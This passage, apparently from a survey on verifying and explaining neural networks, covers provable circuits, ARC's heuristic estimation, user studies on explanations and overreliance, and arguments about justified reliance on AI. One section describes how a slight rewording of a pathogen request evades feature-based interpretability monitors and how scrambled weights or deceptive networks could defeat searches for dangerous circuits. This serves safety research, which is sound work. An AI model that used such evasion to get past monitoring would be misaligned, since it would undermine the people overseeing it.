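| Digits | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 s / 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 s / 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s / 3 min |

All of the proved circuits match throughout the region by construction. Most circuits found by sampling do not, and correcting this takes an average of only one to three extra components. Results for the second guarantee were similar. Depending on the network, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed, and the proved circuits were about the same size.

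*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) presents a related result for language. Its circuit, at the scale of the 2019 language model GPT-2, chooses the right kind of closing quotation mark. A solver verified that the circuit gives the required result on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that each of its three connections is necessary. The solver also found a counterexample outside the list. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that a search for a circuit would return the same one after a limited number of changes to the examples used to find it.

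Compact proofs and provable circuits are still confined to small models, according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026). A certified circuit is also just a list of parts. The verifier can prove that 19 filters reproduce a decision about a photograph, but a person still has to work out what the filters detect.

### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded Gross and colleagues' study but doubts that this kind of work can scale. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes provable guarantees for large neural networks as unworkable in the long term. ARC sees the study as a starting point for something weaker than proof.

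ARC's alternative is the heuristic argument, which replaces the worst case with a best guess. Suppose 100 parts of a network each contribute an unexplained error of 0.01, up or down. In the worst case, the errors add up to 1. If they are unrelated, the total will typically be about 0.1. A heuristic argument presumes that quantities are unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Its conclusion can be wrong, but it can still be useful when part of the network is unexplained.

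This differs from testing, which also gives estimates. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the difference by estimating what share of numbers below 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. If 60 out of 100 randomly chosen numbers do, sampling gives an estimate of 60%. ARC's method starts from the presumption that half of all numbers do and that checking one number gives no information about the others. The 100 checked numbers therefore affect the estimate only through their own tiny share of the total, and it stays within a hundred-millionth of one half. ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never relies on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour seen so far. This matters for safety because a model might behave well in every test and badly elsewhere.

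In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted the more concrete goal of beating random sampling, as *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) explains. ARC achieved this for one kind of network in May 2026. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates a network's average output without running it on any input. For a single ReLU whose input follows the standard normal distribution, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, which anyone can calculate without drawing samples. The method does something similar for whole layers. It starts with the distribution of the inputs and computes the averages and correlations of each layer's activity from those of the layer before, correcting for departures from the normal distribution. Bound propagation also works layer by layer, but it computes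 limits instead of distributions.

For a network with n neurons per layer, and a small enough target error ε, the computing time grows as

n/ε² for this method and n²/ε² for sampling.

Wu and colleagues proved this for networks with smooth polynomial functions in place of ReLUs. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling needed for the same accuracy. It did particularly well on rare events. A million samples reveal almost nothing about an event with a probability of one in 100 million, but with similar computation the method sometimes estimated probabilities that small to within 30%. Such estimates would be useful to safety engineers assessing the risk of crashes.

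But so far the method works only on networks with random constants, which haven't learned anything. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training creates specific relationships between neurons that the estimate would have to account for. ARC hopes to detect these relationships as they form during training and supply them to the estimator as "advice". *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

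Paul Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks good explanations of what networks do very likely exist, but that the chance that finding them is tractable is less than 50%. For now, he writes, nobody can predict from a leading model's internals how often it will solve simple, randomly generated mathematics problems, so researchers have to run the model and count.

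### What a search for dangerous circuits can show

Suppose an engineer finds a circuit in a driving network that keeps the brakes off whenever a certain sticker is in view. The engineer can confirm this by showing the car the sticker, and can then try to remove the circuit. Finding the circuit shows that it is enough to produce the behaviour on the inputs tested, or throughout a region of inputs if a verifier has checked it. Other parts of the network might be able to produce the behaviour too. In the toy network, v₁ alone is a complete circuit for the output, and so are v₂ and v₄ together.

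Failing to find a dangerous circuit proves much less, partly because the features researchers read can be misleading. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a request about growing a pathogen. With the original wording, the most active features concerned pathogen cultures, and someone monitoring them would have blocked the request. After a slight rewording, the features concerned workplace culture, and the request would have got through.

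Ladner and Althoff tested sparse autoencoders and similar tools on five families of language models, comparing the 20 strongest features before and after a change of wording. After the most damaging single-word substitutions they found, the equivalent of 11 to 18 of the 20 remained on average, depending on the model and tool. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, 5 to 14 remained. Special training brought one of GPT-2's autoencoders much closer to the model, but they could still prove only that 2 or 3 of the top 20 features would remain. The instability may come partly from GPT-2 itself, since its next-word prediction changed after 21% of the single-word substitutions.

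The danger may also lie in how parts work together. *A Mike's-Eye View* points out that no single neuron can be deceptive, so finding each neuron harmless on its own would not prove the network harmless. It also mentions that a network's constants might be scrambled in a way that makes searching them for a dangerous circuit hopeless. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient inspection of its code reveals more than running it would. ARC's plan to watch the network during training is partly an attempt to get around this problem.

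A proof about a network's outputs doesn't depend on finding every circuit inside it. The braking network provably brakes whenever s and p are at least 0.6, so no undiscovered circuit can keep the brakes off for those readings. Nobody can yet prove anything comparable about a large language model, so inspecting its internals may be worthwhile even though the inspection is incomplete.

None of the experiments described here tested whether understanding a network made it safer to use. In their survey, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding models makes them safer, and consider it unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss. They treat mechanistic interpretability as one method among many, to be combined with such tests, and warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence. A developer who reports finding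 no dangerous circuit should therefore also report how often the same search finds deliberately planted circuits.

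## Do explanations help people rely on a system when they should?

An explanation can correctly describe a model, and even be proved accurate, without improving anyone's decisions. To test whether explanations help, researchers give some people a system's advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation.

### Following more advice, right or wrong

Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance requires avoiding both, so people have to tell good advice from bad in each case. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of weighing the evidence.

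Suppose the braking network only advises a remote operator, who decides whether the car should stop. The advice is right in 80 of 100 encounters. Researchers show it to one group of operators alone and to another group with an explanation, and get these averages:

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice followed | 56 of 80 (70%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Wrong advice followed | 10 of 20 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
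| Correct decisions | 66 of 100 | 72 of 100 |

The explanation raised accuracy by six points, but it also made the operators worse at catching the network's mistakes. They simply followed more advice of both kinds. Accuracy rose because most of the advice was right. If an explanation makes people follow all advice more often by an amount d, and a share a of the advice is right, accuracy changes by

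d × (2a − 1).

Here that is 10 × 0.6, or 6 points. In thick fog, where the advice might be right only 40% of the time, the same explanation would lower accuracy by 2 points.

An operator who followed all the advice would get 80 decisions right, more than either group, but would never catch an error. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Suppose wrong advice always means continuing towards a real obstacle, and rejecting right advice always causes a needless stop. The explanation then prevents eight needless stops but causes two more collisions.

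Asking people how much they trust a system doesn't measure whether they rely on it when they should, because a questionnaire gives one rating for the whole system. Two operators could both rate their trust at 5 out of 7 while one overrides 18 of 20 wrong recommendations and the other overrides none.

### How to measure appropriate reliance

The simplest remedy is to report the two middle figures separately: how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. But even these can mislead, because someone who agrees with the advice may have reached the same answer without it. Many researchers therefore ask people to decide alone first, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe two measures that this makes possible:

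- relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer;
- relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that used measures of this kind or simpler counts of over- and underreliance. In 20 of them, people decided before seeing the advice, and in 20 the participants were novices, mostly members of the public or paid online workers. About a third used a simulated AI system. These experiments measure reliance more carefully than most, but a person who has already committed to an answer may treat advice differently from a driver who sees it while still deciding.

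Following wrong advice is also not always a mistake in judgement. The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld pointed out in 2023 that reliance can be graded by its outcome or by the strategy behind it. If the remote operator knows that the advice is right 80% of the time but cannot tell when it is wrong, the best available strategy is to follow all of it. An experiment that counts the other 20% as overreliance is then measuring the operator's lack of information.

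### The combined evidence from 27 articles

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 experiments from 27 articles. Every task had answers that were either right or wrong. Each participant worked in only one condition, so practice in one condition could not improve performance in another.

To compare tasks of different difficulty, Haag expressed each effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary. If scores on a task have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a difference of 6 points.

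People who received AI advice with explanations beat people who received no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76). This figure mostly reflects the value of the advice itself. The effect of explanations appears only in the comparison with people who received the advice alone:

| Advice with explanation compared with advice alone | Effect | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All experiments | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
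| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| All except high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

On a task with a standard deviation of 12 points, an effect of 0.09 is about one point. This is probably an overestimate, because the effect was largest in the experiments with the weakest methods, such as those that excluded participants afterwards or didn't describe how they assigned people to groups. In the most careful experiments the effect was 0.05, which is not significantly different from zero. The differences between types of explanation weren't significant either.

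A small average effect could result from large benefits on some tasks and harm on others. Haag found moderate variation between experiments and concludes that the effect depends heavily on the task. But when he excluded the five most unusual of the 68 results, most of the variation disappeared and the average changed only slightly, to 0.10. If explanations help a lot on some kinds of task, those tasks were rare in this sample.

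The analysis covers only accuracy. By the formula above, explanations could produce a small gain just by making people slightly more willing to follow advice that was usually right. Individual experiments are needed to show whether people also got better at catching errors.

### Doctors diagnosing with explanations

The most favourable recent result comes from radiology. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 cases each. For each case, they saw a short description and at least one scan, then typed a diagnosis. One group worked without help. The others received output from GPT-4, now an old language model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step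 written reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the model's written reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors recognise and correct the model's errors.

The study's figures give little support for that conclusion. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the written reasoning followed it 30.4% of the time. Those who saw a wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation followed it 30.6% of the time, or 25.0% in cases where the short accompanying text was correct. The reasoning didn't make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting bad advice. This is a weak test, because the model made only four errors in one group and five in the other, and not all on the same cases.

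Some of the gain may simply reflect better advice, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was equally correct in every group, the written reasoning had no significant effect, though they note that this excludes some of the cases where the model's help mattered most. In a different analysis, which kept all the cases and adjusted for whether the advice was right, radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better. Their advantage over those who saw only the diagnosis was no longer significant at the 5% level after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

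The list of five diagnoses had a clearer but harmful effect. Radiologists who saw it followed a wrong first suggestion between 63% and 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so doctors stop looking for others. Doctors use such lists themselves to avoid settling on an answer too early, so a format that suits professional practice can still increase overreliance.

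*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 76 dermatologists each judged 16 pictures of skin lesions, half melanomas and half harmless moles. They first saw each picture with only the AI system's diagnosis. At least two weeks later they saw the same pictures in the same order, with an added explanation that named the features typical of a melanoma or a mole and outlined them on the picture. Their accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of lesion, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, which is slightly less than one extra correct answer for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

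The dermatologists always saw the explanations in the second round, and no group judged the pictures twice without them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of practice. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that doctors have poor memories for medical images, which makes it less likely that practice alone explains the improvement. The dermatologists also agreed with the system slightly more often in the second round (87.4% of cases, up from 85.5%), so part of the improvement could have come from following a system that was usually right.

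Explanations tend to raise people's confidence more reliably than their accuracy. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients, first alone, then with a recommended dose, and then with the dose and an explanation. On average, their doses differed from what an expert panel would have given by 1.14 units alone, 1.01 with the recommendation and 0.89 with the explanation added, but the improvement from adding the explanation was not significant. Their confidence on a ten-point scale rose from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5.

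He and colleagues also tested ten cases with false explanations, which they made by shuffling the factors and their contributions. The clinicians didn't know these explanations were false. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases became a loss, especially for the less experienced doctors, so the clinicians were responding to the content of the explanations. But the score combined accuracy with confidence, so it doesn't show how often they noticed that something was wrong or how often the false reasons misled them.

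*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of medical images, and describes the evidence as "methodologically fragile". Attributions, such as heat maps over a scan, often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions and automation bias was unclear. Explanations that used similar cases or familiar medical concepts did better in several studies. The dermatologists' explanations were of this kind. Haag found no such advantage for similar cases, though most of the experiments in that analysis were not about medicine.

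### Explanations as persuasion

One possible reason for these results is that people take a fluent explanation as a sign that the system is competent, so they agree with it more often whether or not its answer is right.

One recent experiment fits this account well. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars to decide whether asking prices were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The experimenters chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw a written explanation.

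Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each of 308 people answered eight questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which answered half of them correctly. Theta's answers came alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both.

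| Task and form of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car prices, no explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% |
| Car prices, explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% |
| Factual questions, answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Factual questions, explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Factual questions, sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Factual questions, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

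In both experiments, explanations led people to follow more of the correct advice but did not reduce how much wrong advice they followed. In the car experiment, the share of wrong advice that people overrode went from 40.0% without explanations to 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues nevertheless report that explanations increased "appropriate reliance", by which they mean the share of final decisions that were correct. That share rose by about three percentage points. They say explicitly that this does not mean people got better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

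People agreed with Theta's bare answers to factual questions more often when those answers were wrong than when they were right. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of a test group could answer correctly, so the wrong answer was often the one people would have given anyway. Asking people to decide before they saw Theta's answer would reveal this kind of coincidental agreement.

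A second part of the car experiment gives even better evidence that explanations persuade people. Some participants saw three verdicts: one based on the photographs, one based on the technical details, and the overall advice. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the first two verdicts agreed, but participants still treated agreement as a sign that it was right. Seeing the separate verdicts made them follow right advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) and override wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). This change occurred when the verdicts agreed. Disagreement, which might have made people more careful, had no detectable effect.

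Persuasion can help when people rely on a system too little. The participants in the car experiment overrode correct advice about twice as often as wrong advice, so they introduced roughly two errors for every one they corrected. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the best group. Underreliance was the larger problem for these participants, and an explanation that made them follow more advice improved their decisions. But a company that employs a human operator to catch a system's mistakes gets no benefit from an explanation that makes the operator agree with the system more.

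Persuasion also can't fully explain the results, because it doesn't account for the different effect of links to sources. Links alone led people to follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which no explanation in either experiment did. People opened a link in only about 28% of cases. When the links came with an explanation, people followed 76.9% of wrong answers, up from 68.2% with links alone.

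### Explanations as a cheaper way to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only if it lets a person verify the answer, whether or not it describes the model's reasoning. This would explain why links helped, since a reader can open a page about Brazil and look up its population.

It would also explain why Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers did this. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put just under half of them in Brazil. The language model had produced the contradictions by accident, on only three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed.

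Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea more directly in 2023 by varying how much effort it took to check the AI's answer. In five studies, 731 people tried to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations made little difference to overreliance, since people could solve the maze themselves. On hard mazes, where following a marked path was much less work than finding one, explanations reduced overreliance. Explanations that were harder to follow helped less, and paying people more for correct answers also made them less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers.

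Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Suppose an operator earns a £10 bonus for each correct decision, and one recommendation in 20 is wrong. A check that catches every error is worth 50p on average. If checking without an explanation takes effort that the operator values at £1, it isn't worth doing, but an explanation that reduces that effort to 20p makes it worthwhile. If engineers then improve the system until only one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, the check is worth just 1p, and the operator may stop reading even a good explanation. In safety-critical work a single error can do far more than £10 of damage, but the person checking feels the effort every time and may go months without finding an error. In Raees and Papangelis's everyday example of the same trade-off, people take more care over an email to their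 boss than over judging the mood of a tweet.

On this view, most explanations in the experiments failed because they gave people nothing they could easily check. Suppose the remote operator sees the Shapley values calculated earlier for the decision to brake, 0.75 for proximity and −0.15 for speed. Both numbers are correct, but neither helps the operator find out whether there is an obstacle on the road.

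The fog example suggests that an explanation is more useful when its premise is easier to check than the decision. The abductive explanation for not braking was the false proximity reading of 0.4. If the display presents this as "not braking because the nearest obstacle is 60 metres away", an operator with a second camera can see someone 20 metres away and stop the car. Similarly, the equation that accompanied the greatest common divisor let a reader confirm the answer without repeating the search for it.

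Many decisions can't be broken down like this. A heat map can direct a radiologist to a shadow on a scan, which saves time searching, but the radiologist still has to judge whether the shadow is a tumour. Fok and Weld think most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. If they are right, better explanation methods will do little to reduce overreliance on the system in those tasks.

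The radiologists' results also don't fully fit this account. Written reasoning gave them steps to compare with the scan, which should have made wrong diagnoses easier to reject, but they followed such diagnoses about as often as before. Perhaps the steps were too hard to check, or four wrong cases were too few to reveal a difference. A better experiment would give doctors equally fluent explanations of the same wrong diagnoses, some with an error they could verify on the scan and some without.

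Explanations can both persuade people and make answers easier to check. People seem to check an explanation, at least sometimes, when doing so is easy. Otherwise they have only its tone and level of detail to go on, and these don't indicate whether the answer is right.

### Making people think first

Another proposal, called cognitive forcing, keeps the explanation the same but makes people think before they accept the system's advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions: asking people to decide before seeing the advice, making them wait for it, and showing it only on request. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations but didn't eliminate it, and people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

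Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the interventions that improved appropriate reliance. They list attributions and similar examples among those that had no effect. Each finding is based on only a few experiments, and most participants were novices.

People who decide before seeing a system's advice may cling to their first answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. A hospital that makes radiologists commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI system's advice might therefore reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. Whether the requirement helps overall depends on how often the system is right and which mistakes do more harm.

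None of this is practical for a driver who has one second to react. But a remote operator deciding whether a stationary car should move off, or a doctor adjusting a dose, has time to form an opinion first.

### Confidence figures, guarantees and operating ranges

A system could tell people how likely it is to be right instead of giving reasons. A confidence figure takes no expertise to read, and it should help if it is lower when the system is wrong.

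Studies of showing people a model's confidence or uncertainty have had mixed results. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that showing a model's confidence helped people trust it more when it was more likely to be right, but was not enough to make their decisions more accurate. They suggest that a warning of low confidence helps only if the person knows something the model doesn't. In their review, Raees and Papangelis classify showing an AI system's uncertainty as having no effect on appropriate reliance. For language models, Kim and colleagues report that only some ways of expressing uncertainty help.

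Conformal prediction, which earlier put error bars on a proximity reading, can also produce a list of possible labels for a picture, with a mathematical guarantee that the list contains the right one at least, say, 95% of the time on average. The list gets longer as the model's uncertainty increases. In a randomised trial in 2024, Jesse Cresswell and colleagues found that people were more accurate with these lists than with fixed-length lists that had the same guarantee. In another 2024 experiment, Dongping Zhang and colleagues found that the lists were no better than a single suggestion for easy pictures but had some advantage for pictures unlike the training data. The guarantee doesn't cover such pictures, so the people who benefited there must have been using the lists as hints. Neither experiment shows how people would respond to the guarantee itself.

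None of the experiments described here tested a proof about a network or a stated operating range, which describes the conditions in which people can depend on a system. Neither appears in Raees and Papangelis's list of common interventions.

An operating range could help. Because of the car-park fault, the manufacturer could tell drivers, "On dry roads, this system will not brake for you below 9 km/h." An engineer can prove this for stationary obstacles, and a driver can check the speedometer before the danger arises instead of having to interpret a decision in the second before a crash. The warning identifies cases where relying on automatic braking is always a mistake, which the explanations in these experiments did not do.

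Drivers might still forget the warning, or remember only that engineers had "verified" the brakes and pay less attention everywhere. An experiment could give drivers in a simulator the warning, an explanation of each decision, or neither, and count how often each group brakes in time. It would need to include failures, such as a sensor blinded by fog, both inside and outside the stated range.

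## Is an explanation needed for reliance to be justified?

In most experiments, explanations did little to help people tell a system's right advice from its wrong advice. Many people nevertheless feel that a doctor who follows a program's advice without any explanation is doing something wrong, even if the patient recovers. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Relying on a system for a high-stakes decision needs a justification.
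2. To have that justification, someone must understand how the system reached its decision.
3. Explanations provide this understanding.
4. So nobody should rely on a system for a high-stakes decision without an explanation.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. If any of them is false, this argument fails, though there could be other good reasons to require explanations.

Believing a result and acting on it need different justifications. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) gives the example of a program that detects an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Two doctors may both be right to believe the program, but one gives antibiotics immediately while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Knowing how the program calculated the risk wouldn't show which doctor made the right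 decision.

Any justification for relying on a system also has to compare it with the alternatives. For example, a hospital that stops using a program to choose drug doses still has to choose them another way.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The claim that justification requires understanding conflicts with ordinary medical practice. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. Babic and colleagues use the example of paracetamol, whose mechanism researchers still don't fully understand. People trust it because it has a long record and because they believe drug regulators want to protect them.

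In 2019 the philosopher Alex London used this comparison to defend opaque AI. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, quote London's description of medical knowledge as "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque". Doctors often know that patients who take a drug tend to recover, but have no good theory of why. Similarly, a neural network's predictions can be accurate without anyone knowing quite why. London argued that careful testing could justify relying on such networks, as clinical trials justify using such drugs. Preferring a simpler but less accurate model could lead to deaths, and London called a blanket preference for such models a "lethal prejudice".

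A convincing explanation can also be worse than none. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning. Trials later showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

But a trial justifies only certain uses of a drug. Ratti and Zuchowski point out that a molecule becomes a treatment only once researchers have established the dose, the timing and the patients it suits. They distinguish reliability under the original test conditions from reliability in a new setting, and want developers to document the conditions in which an AI system works, including its training data, its hardware and the expertise its users need. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, add that aspirin's mechanism stays the same over time, whereas many algorithms change as they receive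 new data. A trial of one version of an algorithm may therefore be weak evidence about a later version.

### A record of being right

Durán and Jongsma defend a more general theory called computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing a program's result if the program is reliable, meaning that its results are trustworthy most of the time. In their example, a program called dose-AI calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff who can't follow the calculation can still be justified in believing that a dose is right, as long as they have evidence that dose-AI is reliable. This evidence can come from comparing its results with known solutions and experimental data, testing whether the results depend on arbitrary features of the model, looking at how similar programs have performed, and asking experts.

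A high test score is not enough to justify relying on a system. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. The network scored 0.954, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Durán still considers its classifications unjustified, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which the network doesn't take into account. For Durán, a system is reliable if it tends to be right across a suitable range of cases, and a good past record doesn't guarantee that.

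This version of reliabilism is more plausible, but it requires some knowledge of what information the network uses. Durán could reject the face classifier without examining its neurons only because its inputs were obviously the wrong kind of evidence. If the network had received a thousand facts about each person, someone would have had to find out which ones affected its classifications.

Being right most of the time is too low a standard for decisions that can kill. Suppose a program has recommended 3,000 insulin doses and none was dangerous. If more than 1 dose in 1,000 were dangerous, the chance of seeing no dangerous doses in 3,000 would be less than 5%. We can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, but a hospital that gives 20,000 doses a year could still average up to 20 dangerous ones. This estimate also assumes that future patients will resemble past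 ones.

### Reasons that justify a decision

Babic and colleagues argue that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People trust paracetamol, for example, without fully understanding how it works. Babic and colleagues also describe an organ-allocation algorithm that penalises owners of red sports cars, which people would trust less if they understood it perfectly.

Motivating reasons move someone to act, while normative reasons count in favour of the act. John gives blood because he thinks he has an infection and knows that the blood service will test for it. These reasons explain what he did but don't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk. Similarly, an appeals judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what went on in the trial judge's mind.

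Suppose an algorithm places a patient named Tom low in the queue for a kidney. LIME or SHAP could give him a list of numbers, but Babic and colleagues think he is owed a moral justification, based on factors such as his medical need, the chance of a successful transplant and a commitment to ignore race. People have to provide this justification, because facts about patients don't determine which moral principles should come first. In an extreme version, 50 older White patients in poor health fill the first 50 places, ahead of 50 young Black patients in good health. It's hard to see how anyone could justify that result, however well they explained the algorithm.

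Babic and colleagues are probably right about what Tom most wants to know, but the two kinds of reasons are harder to separate than they suggest. Suppose the hospital justifies Tom's place by his age and expected survival, when the algorithm actually put him there because of his race. Even if the stated reasons were good, Tom would have a serious complaint. Babic and colleagues accept a similar exception for judges, since evidence that a trial judge had taken a bribe would matter on appeal.

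To rule this out, the hospital needs some facts about how the algorithm decides, but not a full explanation. The hospital could change the race in Tom's record and run the algorithm again. A verifier might even prove that changing a patient's recorded race never affects anyone's place in the queue, although other inputs, such as a patient's address, could still carry information about race.

### Do explanations give understanding?

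The argument for requiring explanations also depends on the assumption that they provide understanding, but post-hoc explanations often don't. Standard attribution methods gave speed a positive, a negative and a zero contribution to the same braking decision. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* reports that Babic compares post-hoc explanations to a court clerk's claim that a judge denied a prisoner parole because of the prisoner's orange shirt. If all the prisoners wear orange, the shirt doesn't explain why any of them was denied parole.

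Durán and Jongsma object that the program producing an explanation is usually opaque too, and that explaining it with another program would only repeat the problem. This objection applies to a heat map that a doctor has to take on faith, but some explanations can be checked without trusting the program that produced them. An engineer can check a counterfactual by running the network, and an abductive explanation comes with a proof. The readable models that Rudin favours don't need a separate program to explain them. Véliz and colleagues also note that Durán and Jongsma call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism doesn't require transparency.

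Landgrebe (2022), in *Certifiable AI*, argues that nobody can explain deep networks, because no causal model can capture the interactions of their millions or billions of terms. According to Landgrebe, XAI researchers have redefined "explanation" to mean interpretation, which gives at best a subjective understanding. Landgrebe instead proposes certified AI, in which developers would specify what a system should do, build it by combining formal logic with statistical learning, and test it before certifying it.

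This argument against explanations goes too far, because "The car would not have braked at a speed of 0.1" is an objective causal claim about the braking network that anyone can test. The argument is stronger against explanations of a whole large network, but certification has difficulties too, since nobody can write a complete specification for recognising pedestrians.

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, make a more moderate case for validation, or establishing that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They classify systems by whether they are valid and whether people can explain them. A well-tested deep network may be valid but opaque, while a simple, poorly tested model may be easy to explain but wrong. They consider the opaque network the better choice in medicine or finance, especially because a clear explanation can lead people to trust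 bad advice. They want independent bodies to test high-risk systems before and after release. But they say validation must not become an excuse for opacity, and developers should still provide explanations when the benefits are significant and the burden is reasonable.

### When the record no longer applies

Defenders of explanation can accept all this but argue that a system's good record applies only to the conditions in which it was achieved. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. People in one postcode live near a toxic factory, so when a scan is unclear, the algorithm correctly treats their cancers as severe. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may keep doing so, and patients may have operations they don't need. This overtreatment is hard to notice because a patient who recovers from an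 unnecessary operation looks like a success.

Ratti and Zuchowski give a similar example, in which a network learns to diagnose COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough, fever and loss of smell. The virus then mutates and these symptoms become less common. Doctors who knew that the network relied on these symptoms could predict that it would make mistakes, but doctors who knew only its accuracy would have to wait for the mistakes to happen.

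A neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than other patients. The rating was accurate because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home might have sent away some of the patients who most needed treatment. London proposes using a system only for the exact task on which it has been tested. That would prevent the mistake, but only if someone notices that deciding who needs treatment is a different task from predicting who will die under normal care. The difference is much easier to notice when people can see what the model has learned about asthma.

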